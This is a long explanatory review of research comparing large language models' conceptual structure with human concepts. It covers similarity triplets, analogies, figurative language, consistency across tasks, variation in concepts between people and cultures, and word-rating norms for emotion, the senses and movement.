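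To check whether the findings held beyond physical objects, Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words. Instruction tuning again had a clear effect (a coefficient of 0.235, against 0.135 for objects), and embedding width again correlated with the match, at 0.56. This supports the claim about which kinds of model do better, but it doesn't establish that any of them understands "jealousy" as people do, because even the best of the 77 models could match people poorly.

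### Why GPT-5.4 and FastText matter

Studdiford and colleagues compared R² with the models' scores on standard benchmarks to check whether more capable models automatically come to share our concepts, which would leave little need for a separate test. The correlation was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied and difficult puzzles, and 0.71 for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. It was 0.68 for IFEval, which tests following instructions, 0.61 for mathematics, and 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories.

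So better models tend to match people better, and a benchmark of broad knowledge is a reasonable way to make a first guess at which models will, but a correlation of 0.74 leaves 45% of the variation in R² unexplained. BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval also correlated less with each other (0.44) than either did with R². This would make sense if doing well on the similarity test takes both knowledge of the objects and the ability to follow instructions.

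The trend did not hold for GPT-5.4, which the researchers included to see roughly how closely a model with excellent benchmark scores could match people. It scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several of the open models, with far lower benchmark scores and at most 42 billion parameters, matched people better. Anyone who needs a model that groups things as people do therefore can't just choose the most capable one.

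GPT-5.4 may still be able to predict how most people would group things. The question "Which item is most similar?" doesn't specify in what respect, so a strong model may use one criterion, such as biological family, and apply it more strictly than people would. Being able to predict people's answers would be only partly reassuring in practice, because a model that sorts cases for someone will usually receive an equally vague instruction.

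The other surprise was the notably high score of FastText, a method published in 2017. FastText gives each word only a static embedding, based on the words that tend to occur near it. It can't answer questions and is far smaller than any of the language models in the study.

One advantage of FastText was that its numbers could be compared without a prompt that might go wrong. But its score also shows that a model can reproduce much of the human layout of 128 common objects by recording only which words occur near each other. The names of animals occur near "zoo" and "wild", and the names of tools near "drill" and "garage". So a similar score from a large language model isn't, on its own, evidence that it has anything richer.

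### Newer models

Two studies from late 2026 test more recent systems. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the human triplets again to test Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that take images. The models were scored on 453,642 human choices held back from training. Even versions that the researchers had trained on other human choices from the same collection predicted only 56.2% to 57.0% of the held-back choices correctly.

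Guessing would give 33.3%, and Du and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 67.2% for people, so the best of these trained versions covered about 70% of the distance between the two. The untrained models did worse. After training, the versions with about 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters all scored within a percentage point of each other, so size made almost no difference. These are modest models by current standards, and a frontier system might do better.

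*CogGym* (2026) does cover frontier systems, but it uses a much wider range of cognitive experiments instead of similarity questions. Its R² measures how well a model's average answers track people's average answers. On the text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.59, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.55 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. The human reference was 0.93, and random answers scored 0.07. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.52, which matches GPT-5.2 within the 0.03 margin of error.

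*CogGym* can't show whether the shortfall comes from different concepts, since its experiments also involve reasoning and other skills. Models have become much more capable since 2024, but both *CogGym* and the GPT-5.4 result show that their agreement with people hasn't risen nearly as fast.

### Completing analogies

An analogy such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to ___" gives people and models far more room to differ than a similarity question does, because it allows thousands of answers instead of two or three. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six models 846 analogies that people had completed for an earlier study. They ran four wordings of the prompt ten times each, which produced 40 answers per model for each analogy.

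To compare the answers, the researchers looked up each word in GloVe, a set of word vectors similar to FastText's. They averaged the vectors of all the human answers to an analogy, did the same for a model's answers, and took the cosine between the two averages. With this method, close answers such as "cat" and "cats" count as almost the same. They also split the human answers randomly into halves and compared the halves with each other.

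The two halves of the human answers had an average similarity of 0.898. GPT-5-mini came closest to people with 0.825, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini with 0.824 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 0.817. Gemma-3-27B was last with 0.781. All six models scored reliably below the human figure. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because each analogy had only about 31 human answers, or about 15 per half, and small samples from the same group differ by chance.

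For opposites, as in "happy is to sad as black is to ___", people and models gave nearly identical answers. Their answers differed when the relation was open to interpretation. Given "diary is to person as biography is to ___", people tended to answer "author", the person who writes it, while models tended to answer "subject", the person it is about. For "beggar is to poverty as child is to ___", the models' most common answer was "innocence", which no human participant gave.

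The researchers asked 390 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each completed analogy preserved the relation. Although the models' answers differed from people's, five of the six models received higher average ratings than the human answers did, with GPT-5-mini ahead by 0.18 points. For "novice is to inexperience as child is to ___", for example, raters preferred the models' "immaturity" to the most common human answer, "youth".

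The models' advantage came from giving less varied answers. A model's most common answer made up 85% of its responses on average, while the most common human answer made up 64%, and people's less common answers were often weak. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model had a significant advantage, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse than people. Part of the difference in variety came from the researchers' settings for the open models, which cut off the least likely words.

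The study therefore distinguishes between answers that people approve of and answers that people give, since a model can give answers people like but wouldn't give themselves. Approval is enough when someone wants help with a crossword, but not when the model is standing in for people, for example to predict how the public will understand a phrase. In that case, the author of the biography is the right answer because it is the one people give, even if the subject is just as good.

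### Rating figurative language

Studies of objects and single words leave out much of what people do with language. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) used 240 sentences, including idioms ("I'm feeling under the weather"), slang ("This food is gas"), jokes, sarcastic remarks and plain statements. Half were altered versions that lost the point, such as "The weather is over me". People and models answered 40 questions about each sentence they were given, rating from 1 to 10 how sarcastic, positive or concerning it was, among other qualities. Each of the 211 student participants rated about 32 sentences, while the models rated all 240.

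The researchers measured agreement in two ways. They averaged the ratings for the sentences of each type and correlated the human averages with the model's. They also used all 40 ratings to calculate distances between sentences and compared people's distances with the model's, a method called representational similarity analysis. Both measures use only the ratings, so "representational" here refers to the relations among a model's ratings, not to its internal representations.

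In an invented example, people rate "break a leg" and "bite the bullet" much alike, as encouraging and not at all violent. A model rates "break a leg" as a threat and "bite the bullet" as even kinder than people do. The model's average for the two idioms may still look human, even though it has placed them far apart.

The researchers also tried two prompts. One repeated the instructions given to the students, and the other added that the model must give a rating between 1 and 10 and justify it in a sentence.

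| Model | Average ratings, plain prompt | Average ratings, stricter prompt | Relations, plain prompt | Relations, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Ratings from GPT-4, Gemma and Mistral matched people's ratings more closely than the relations among the models' ratings matched the relations among people's. The relations matched best for plain and emotional sentences, and less well for idioms, jokes and slang. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that emotional sentences are easier because words such as "sobbed" make the feeling explicit, whereas an idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its words.

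Some drop from ratings to relations is likely whatever the models' concepts are like, because averaging over a whole type of sentence removes errors about individual sentences, while the distances keep them. Comparing two groups of students should show how much of the drop is real, but the paper gives two different ranges for their agreement on relations. It was 0.95 to 1.00 in the study with the plain prompt and 0.75 to 0.85 in the one with the stricter prompt, although rewording a model's prompt shouldn't affect how well students agree with one another. With the stricter prompt, GPT-4 scored between 0.60 and 0.85 on the various types of meaningful sentence, which is clearly below the higher human range but overlaps the lower one. The direction of the finding is therefore credible, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

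A further comparison of three Gemma models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, found no steady improvement with size. The largest was much better than the middle one on slang (0.69 against 0.43) and better on sarcasm (0.71 against 0.59), but for emotional sentences the match on relations declined across the series, from 0.70 to 0.31. The models belong to different generations and differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does show that an upgrade can improve the match on one kind of language and worsen it on another.

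### What the answers can and can't reveal

These experiments require only a model's answers, so researchers can test GPT-5.4 or any other closed system. A regulator or a hospital could do the same with a product it was considering buying.

People and models rarely take exactly the same test. The human answers in THINGS come from people looking at photographs, while Studdiford and colleagues gave their models words. Such a difference could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its concepts, as the missing colours in GPT-3.5's embedding show.

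The wording and format of the question also affect the results. Llama-3.2-3B's match with people on the relations among figurative sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.19 when the prompt became stricter, while GPT-4's barely changed. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), models had to convey a hidden pair of THINGS objects, such as a grapefruit and a tap, by choosing from a fixed menu of hints, such as "about the size of a football". When the menu was an ordinary multiple-choice list with labelled options, reordering the options changed the models' choices at least as often as if they had been guessing, and the choices carried no measurable information about the objects.

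With a different way of scoring, the choices did depend on the objects. Even so, in 8 of 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, Huynh couldn't distinguish the model's strategy from picking hints at random. Huynh hasn't yet collected human answers, so the study doesn't show how much the models differ from people. The results are a reason to shuffle the options and vary the wording before blaming a low score on a model's concepts, and not to take consistent answers as a sign that the model shares human concepts.

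The choice of items also limits the conclusions. THINGS consists of concrete objects that people can photograph and name. The emotion words, analogies and figurative sentences extend the range, but most of the evidence still concerns objects such as lions and banjos. The concepts that matter most when a model helps with a decision, such as "urgent", "fair" or "suitable", are abstract and disputed, so a model's agreement with people about concrete objects is weak evidence that it shares these concepts.

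Finally, a model's answers only partly show what happens inside it. An old theory treats an analogy as a parallelogram, in which the step from "king" to "queen" has the same direction and length as the step from "man" to "woman". In the analogy study, people gave higher ratings to completions that fitted this pattern in GloVe, and the models' completions fitted it better than people's did. But when Liu and colleagues examined the internal activity of the four open models, the pattern there predicted the ratings much less well than the pattern in GloVe. The completions therefore don't establish that the models work out analogies with parallelograms.

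Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured how much a model's answers reveal about its internal activity, using eight open models whose activity they could inspect. In one task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the other, it freely produced five associations with a noun. The researchers collected more than 17.5 million responses covering 5,000 nouns, and calculated how similar the words were according to each task and according to the model's internal activity.

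Similarities from the multiple-choice task correlated with the internal ones at 0.43 on average, compared with only 0.18 for free association. Restricting the options helped because it made the model compare words that it would never have brought up together. This supports using triplets and similar tasks over open-ended ones. Still, a model's multiple-choice answers only partly reflected its internal similarities, and the internal activity of the other seven models predicted them better, at 0.74. Some of the shortfall is noise, since each noun was offered as a possible answer for each of the others only once.

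## How stable concepts are across tasks and across people

A model that matches people on a triplet task may stop matching them when the task changes. If it has a stable concept of "cobra", its answers on different tasks should relate cobras to crocodiles and hammers in much the same way. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in people and in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. It used 30 concepts, of which 15 were tools, such as "anvil" and "vacuum cleaner", and 15 were reptiles and amphibians, such as "gecko" and "toad".

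### Three ways to ask about the same 30 things

In one task, about 1,000 Dutch speakers in Belgium had each listed around ten features for several words, and four raters had judged which features were true of which things. In a triplet task, 18 Americans answered 3,600 questions about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Finally, ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

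GPT-3 did all three tasks. Its feature lists left out a great deal, so the researchers also asked it a yes-or-no question about each of the 17,400 combinations of a concept and a feature, which raised the number of matches from 786 to 7,845.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a layout of the 30 concepts. They then used a measure closely related to Procrustes R² to calculate how much of the variation in one layout was explained by another.

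| Layouts compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

GPT-3's feature answers were very close to people's. They explained 89% of the variation in people's feature lists and 89% of the variation in people's similarity ratings, which is more than people's own triplet choices explained (72%). GPT-3's triplet choices were also fairly close, explaining 69% to 82% of the variation in the three human layouts. Its similarity ratings matched less well, explaining 51% of the variation in people's ratings, 32% in their feature lists and only 14% in their triplet choices.

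Most of GPT-3's inconsistency therefore came from one task. Its features and triplets agreed with each other as well as people's triplets and ratings did.

### Does GPT-3 lack a conceptual core?

Suresh and colleagues explain the result with a theory of human memory. On this theory, a person draws on one central store of knowledge about cobras whether listing features, rating pairs or naming a picture, and the store changes little from task to task. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because it recalculates its numbers for each word from the surrounding text, including the instructions. New instructions could therefore change how its concepts are arranged. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model may have no coherent core behind its answers.

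The data also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 knew how the 30 things were related but was bad at using a seven-point scale. Two of Google's FLAN models, which the researchers also tested, made similar mistakes. Asked whether a shovel was more like an alligator or a spanner, both chose the alligator. One answered "Dangerous" when the only options were "caiman" and "crocodile". These mistakes look more like trouble with the test than an unusual concept of shovels. When the researchers prompted models to reason step by step before answering, the models' answers came closer to people's. But only some models became more consistent with themselves, and none became as consistent as people, which gives some support to the idea of a missing core.

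The choice of concepts probably made people look more consistent than they are, because the split between tools and reptiles accounts for most of the layout. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* reports a comparison across many more concepts. It presents a large collection of features that people listed for everyday things. Across 415 concepts, the similarity matrix from this collection correlated at 0.624 with one from an earlier collection. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 96% because the measures differ, but it is far from perfect agreement between two groups of people doing much the same task.

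*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result for the claim that human concepts stay consistent across cultures while models' concepts vary by task. It is unclear whether current models would still show the gap on these three tasks. They follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so the problem with ratings may have shrunk or disappeared.

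Some newer evidence favours a common core. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a single set of internal representations from Llama 3 70B to predict several kinds of human judgement: similarity ratings, odd-one-out choices, category membership, and ratings on features such as size. A common core would be expected to serve many tasks in this way. However, the researchers made these predictions themselves from the representations. The model may not use the same representations when it answers questions, so its answers to different tasks could still conflict.

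### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Another test of consistency is whether a model can use a concept that it defines correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o failed this test. It explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

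Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding. Formally, an interpretation f labels each possible example of a concept valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if every interpretation a person might hold that agrees with f* on S also agrees with f* everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. An exam written for people can therefore overstate a model's understanding if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people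 never do.

The researchers first tested understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones.

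| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate for that task. Guessing would get half of the answers right, so doubling the rate makes 1 equivalent to guessing. When the keystone also required some correct classifications, so that reciting a definition was not enough, models' later answers improved only modestly.

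The study's weak point is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give such a combination of right and wrong answers, but they didn't test any humans. They offer only examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author also thinks the doubling inflates the results, and halves the rates for all three tasks. This overcorrects, because the study says it doubled only the classification rate. The author still expects people to make fewer of these mistakes than the models did.

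Some failures may also reflect the difficulty of the task. Plenty of people can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is but would struggle to write 14 lines of correct iambic pentameter. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well someone shows it on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either. The labels for the psychology questions are also open to dispute. Behavioural scientists assigned them by judging 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

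A further test avoids most of these objections because it compares a model only with itself. The researchers asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 31%. Models trained to reason at length before answering were much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 2%. So some models were highly consistent on this measure by 2025.

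Reasoning models did less well on the study's other automated test, in which a model wrote new questions about an exam topic, answered them, and then graded its own answers. By this test's standard, o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues treat each wrong grade as a sign of misunderstanding. But a wrong grade could also come from an arithmetic slip or a badly written question, so this test is weaker evidence about concepts than the simpler one.

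### Newer models and grid puzzles

A model can also give right answers without using the intended concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the bottom shape in a stack of coloured shapes. The model instead looked for the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked because the shapes on top covered parts of the bottom one. The rule fitted every example in the puzzle but would fail on very similar puzzles in which another shape filled a smaller share of its rectangle.

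*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models for this kind of gap, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. Normally a model only has to apply the rule to one new grid. Here it also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result.

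The models solved 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the normal way but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. Mixing the tests exposed more failures than repeating a single one, but the difference was small (25.5% against 20.2%) and nearly vanished when the researchers left out the task of inventing a pair.

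Beger and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test. The mistaken answer was consistent with the model's program only 21% of the time. Some of this mismatch is expected, because a correct program and a wrong answer can rarely agree. Still, only about a fifth of the mistakes could have come from models faithfully following a slightly different rule from the one the designers intended.

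GPT-5.4's results also varied between runs. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. The models had fairly little time to reason, so some of these failures may be simple mistakes. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, but they didn't measure how many people would pass all five tests.

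These puzzles test rules that a model has just worked out, while concepts like "cobra" and "hammer" appear very often in its training data. The results show that 2026 models can still state a rule and then break it, but not that their everyday concepts shift from task to task the way GPT-3's seemed to.

### How many concepts of "penguin" do people have?

In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether common words have a single ordinary meaning. They recruited 1,799 Americans and assigned each one an animal, such as a finch or a penguin, or a politician, such as Abraham Lincoln or Donald Trump. Participants answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch,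 a whale or a penguin?" Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

The researchers sorted people into groups whose members gave similar answers. They used a method called a Chinese restaurant process, which doesn't require fixing the number of groups in advance. It is named after an imagined restaurant where each new guest either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Before the answers are taken into account, a new person joins a group of x people with probability x/(n + θ) and starts a new group with probability θ/(n + θ), where n is the number of people already sorted. The researchers set θ to 1, so the hundredth person has a 1% chance of starting a new group. The method then balances this bias toward few groups against how well each grouping predicts the answers. It also allows for people contradicting themselves 12% of the time, so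 that ordinary slips don't create extra groups.

With about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species:

Ŝ = S_obs + [(n − 1)/n]·f₁²/(2f₂)

S_obs is the number of versions found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of versions held by one person, and f₂ is the number held by two. Many versions with only one holder suggest that more remain unseen. For example, if 90 people hold 8 versions, of which 4 have one holder and 2 have two, the estimate is 12. Marti and colleagues used a refinement of this formula to estimate that roughly 5 to 50 versions of each concept exist in the population.

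People often held different versions of the same concept, so the variation wasn't limited to a few people with rare versions. The chance that two randomly chosen people held the same version ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. People were also largely unaware of this variation and expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

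Marti and colleagues also report that people agreed with one another 50% of the time on average, and from 33% to 62% depending on the word. An ordinary rate of agreement can't be as low as 33%, because each question had only two possible answers. If people split evenly on every question, two of them would agree about half the time, and an uneven split would raise that. The published figure must therefore measure something else or contain an error. The study's estimate of the number of versions of each concept doesn't depend on this figure.

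A bigger problem is that "more similar" is vague, which also complicated GPT-5.4's result. One person may pair a penguin with a chicken because both are birds, and another may pair it with a seal because both swim and live in cold places. Both people know all these facts about penguins, so their answers could reflect different habits of comparison rather than different concepts.

A second experiment partly answers this objection by asking 1,000 people direct yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The same method found 6 to 11 versions for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided about whether seals are graceful, though some of them may have meant different things by "graceful".

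### Shared outlines, different details

Marti and colleagues asked about a different level of detail than Suresh and colleagues did, and they treated individuals differently. These differences may explain why Marti and colleagues' finding seems to contradict the 96% agreement that Suresh and colleagues found between Belgian feature lists and American triplet choices.

Suresh and colleagues drew their triplets at random from 15 tools and 15 reptiles. In 52% of the possible questions, one option belongs to the same category as the target and the other doesn't ("Is a hammer more like a saw or a toad?"). Another 22% offer two options from the target's own category, such as a saw and a chisel for the hammer. The remaining 26% have no sensible answer, such as whether a shovel is more like a caiman or a crocodile. If people always agreed on the first kind of question and answered the rest at random,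 two people would give the same answer 76% of the time. Suresh and colleagues report 75%. People presumably agree about some of the finer questions, but these figures suggest that they do so little more often than chance.

Marti and colleagues' ten animals were a finch, a robin, a chicken, an eagle, an ostrich, a penguin, a salmon, a seal, a dolphin and a whale. Dividing this set in any one way isn't enough to answer most questions about it, so the answers depend more on people's detailed views.

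Suresh and colleagues also combined many people's answers before comparing tasks. Pooling cancels out individual quirks, so two large groups can produce almost identical layouts even if the people within each group differ. Their figures therefore show that the average layout is stable, even though individuals vary around it, as Marti and colleagues found. Pooling also made the comparison with GPT-3 uneven. The human layout combined ten people's ratings, but the study describes no similar pooling for GPT-3's ratings, which were the ones that failed.

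Abstract words seem to follow the same pattern. In *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts*, people picked the odd one out from each of the 19,600 possible triplets of 50 abstract nouns, and the researchers collected two complete sets of answers. Categories of abstract words reappeared across large groups of people and different tasks. Eleven of the 50 words had no category, which the researchers say may be because they kept only categories that appeared in both sets and met a minimum size.

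So a model should be able to match people's broad groupings fairly easily, and a failure there would be a serious warning. Finer questions often have no single human answer to match.

### Whose concepts do models match?

Belgium and the United States are both wealthy Western countries, so agreement between Belgians and Americans can't show that concepts are the same everywhere. Psychologists call such populations WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). These populations supply most participants in psychological research and much of the text on which models train.

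*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with people from many countries. Its most relevant test for concepts resembles a triplet task. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because both are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair. People in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies tend to pair things by category, while people elsewhere more often pair them by how they go together in life. The researchers gave GPT 20 such triplets 1,100 times and compared its answers with those from 31 populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

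People differ in which relation they find more important, since everyone who knows the words knows that shampoo is for hair. This difference could still affect practical work. A model asked to sort a shop's stock might put all the brushes together, while its users would expect a hairbrush beside the shampoo. Almost all of the human answers came from volunteers on one website, who may be more Westernised than their compatriots. If so, the test would understate the differences between populations.

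Atari and colleagues also asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…" It mostly gave personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies do when they describe themselves. People in other societies more often mention family ties and social roles.

The study's best-known result comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. The researchers used answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations to calculate how closely each nation's average answers tracked GPT's. They then compared the results with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. GPT matched people less closely in more culturally distant nations, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had data on both. The match was closer in richer countries and in those where more people use the internet, which fits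 the explanation that GPT learned mainly from text by people in such places. But the survey questions are about values rather than concepts.

Later work tested whether models can take on another culture's outlook when asked. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave six open models a questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty, purity and fairness. Each model answered it 50 times from the perspective of each of 19 cultures. Human answers varied a good deal between cultures, especially on loyalty, authority and purity. Mistral 7B's answers differed reliably between cultures on only 2 of the 36 questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's on 21.

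Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, separated the cultures on 34 of the 36 questions, and its answers were the closest to people's overall. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen did worse than the 7B version, while the large Mistral model did much better than the small one. On average, the models' answers were especially far from those of Japanese participants. The questionnaire again measured values more than concepts, and Münker left out the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

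### What averaging over people hides

Most comparisons reduce human answers to one "human choice" before testing a model against it. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) used the majority vote for each of 2,555 triplets, with at least 17 people answering each one. Under this method, a model that sides with 8 people against 9 is penalized as much as one that disagrees with all 17.

A majority can also express a view that no individual holds. Imagine three people who rank how similar three animals are to a penguin:

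| Person | Most similar | Next | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | chicken | seal | salmon |
| Ben | seal | salmon | chicken |
| Carla | salmon | chicken | seal |

Two of the three people find the chicken more similar than the seal, two find the seal more similar than the salmon, and two find the salmon more similar than the chicken. These majority answers form a cycle, so no arrangement of points in a space can reproduce them. Researchers who built an embedding from these votes would have to treat some of the votes as errors, even though each person was consistent.

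The safest approach is to keep individual answers and check whether a model's answers resemble those of some real group of people. If a model stands in for a whole population, its answers should also vary as people's do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested this in ten small open models with 7 billion parameters each. To simulate different people, the researchers made the models' answers more random or told each model to answer as a person of a given race, gender, home town, age and job.

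In one experiment, the models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. Human participants had done this twice for each word, and their own two choices were usually closer together than the choices of different people, a sign that individuals differ in stable ways. Every model with reported results showed this pattern less strongly than people did. For example, people associated "optimism" with a wide range of colours, while the models' choices clustered around a few.

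In the other experiment, the researchers asked the models Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians and used the same method to look for different versions of each concept. Most models again showed less diversity than people. Unlike people, they showed no clear tendency to vary more about politicians than about animals. Models trained to give answers that people or another AI system prefer were generally less diverse than similar models without this preference training.

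How far the models fell short is uncertain because estimates for people differ. Murthy and colleagues put the probability that people hold more than one version of a concept at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Marti and colleagues, who collected the data, put it close to 1 for every word. If their figure is right, the models fell even further short. The models are also small and several generations old, so the gap could be quite different today.

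The experiment also shows why random variation is a poor substitute for human diversity. The simulated people agreed with one another no more often than real people do, and sometimes less, but their answers rarely formed distinct groups as real people's answers did. The variation was more like one person answering carelessly many times than like many people holding different views about penguins.

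## Rating words for emotion, the senses and movement

A rating scale tells people what to compare, whereas a question like "Is a penguin more like a chicken or a seal?" leaves them to decide. Psychologists ask people how exciting a word is, or how strongly they experience a thing by smelling it or using their hands, and publish the average ratings for thousands of words as a set of "norms". Researchers can give a model the same words and nearly the same instructions, and see on which scales its ratings match people's.

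The scales for the senses and movement are also relevant to an older debate among researchers about how much a model can learn without "grounding", the link between a concept and experience through the senses and the body.

### Agreement from emotion to movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2023 on 4,442 English words that people had rated for two datasets, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. The Glasgow Norms, from 829 people, supplied seven scales: how good or bad a word is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal), how much in control it makes people feel (dominance), how large the thing it names is, how masculine or feminine it is, how concrete it is, and how easy it is to imagine. The Lancaster Norms, from 3,500 people, supplied six scales for the senses,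 covering the usual five and interoception, which is the feeling of hunger and other states inside the body. They also supplied five scales for movement, covering the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. When the researchers used the original Lancaster instructions, the model answered that it had no body and couldn't experience anything. They therefore asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word, so the models predicted what people would report, while the human raters reported their own experience.

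On average ratings, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.93 for both valence and concreteness. Overall, all four models matched people less well on the senses and movement than on the Glasgow scales. However, GPT-4's correlations for two of the Glasgow scales, arousal (0.64) and dominance (0.63), were lower than those for touch (0.76) and the hands and arms (0.66).

The researchers also tested whether each model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's did. The four models and seven Glasgow scales gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them the model's match was not reliably worse than another person's. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement.

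| Model | Glasgow scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. On sight, touch and the use of the hands, its ratings matched a typical person's more closely than another person's did. It fell furthest short on hearing.

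Doing as well as another person is a modest standard, because one person's ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 and otherwise differ only by random noise, the average of a large crowd will correlate with each of them at about 0.71. A model that has learned the average view should therefore beat a single person, so one that only does as well as a person still has a good deal to learn. Failing this standard is therefore more informative than meeting it. Each Lancaster scale also had far fewer pairs of people (105 or 196, against 22,730 for Glasgow), so a shortfall is harder to detect there and the real drop may be larger than the counts suggest.

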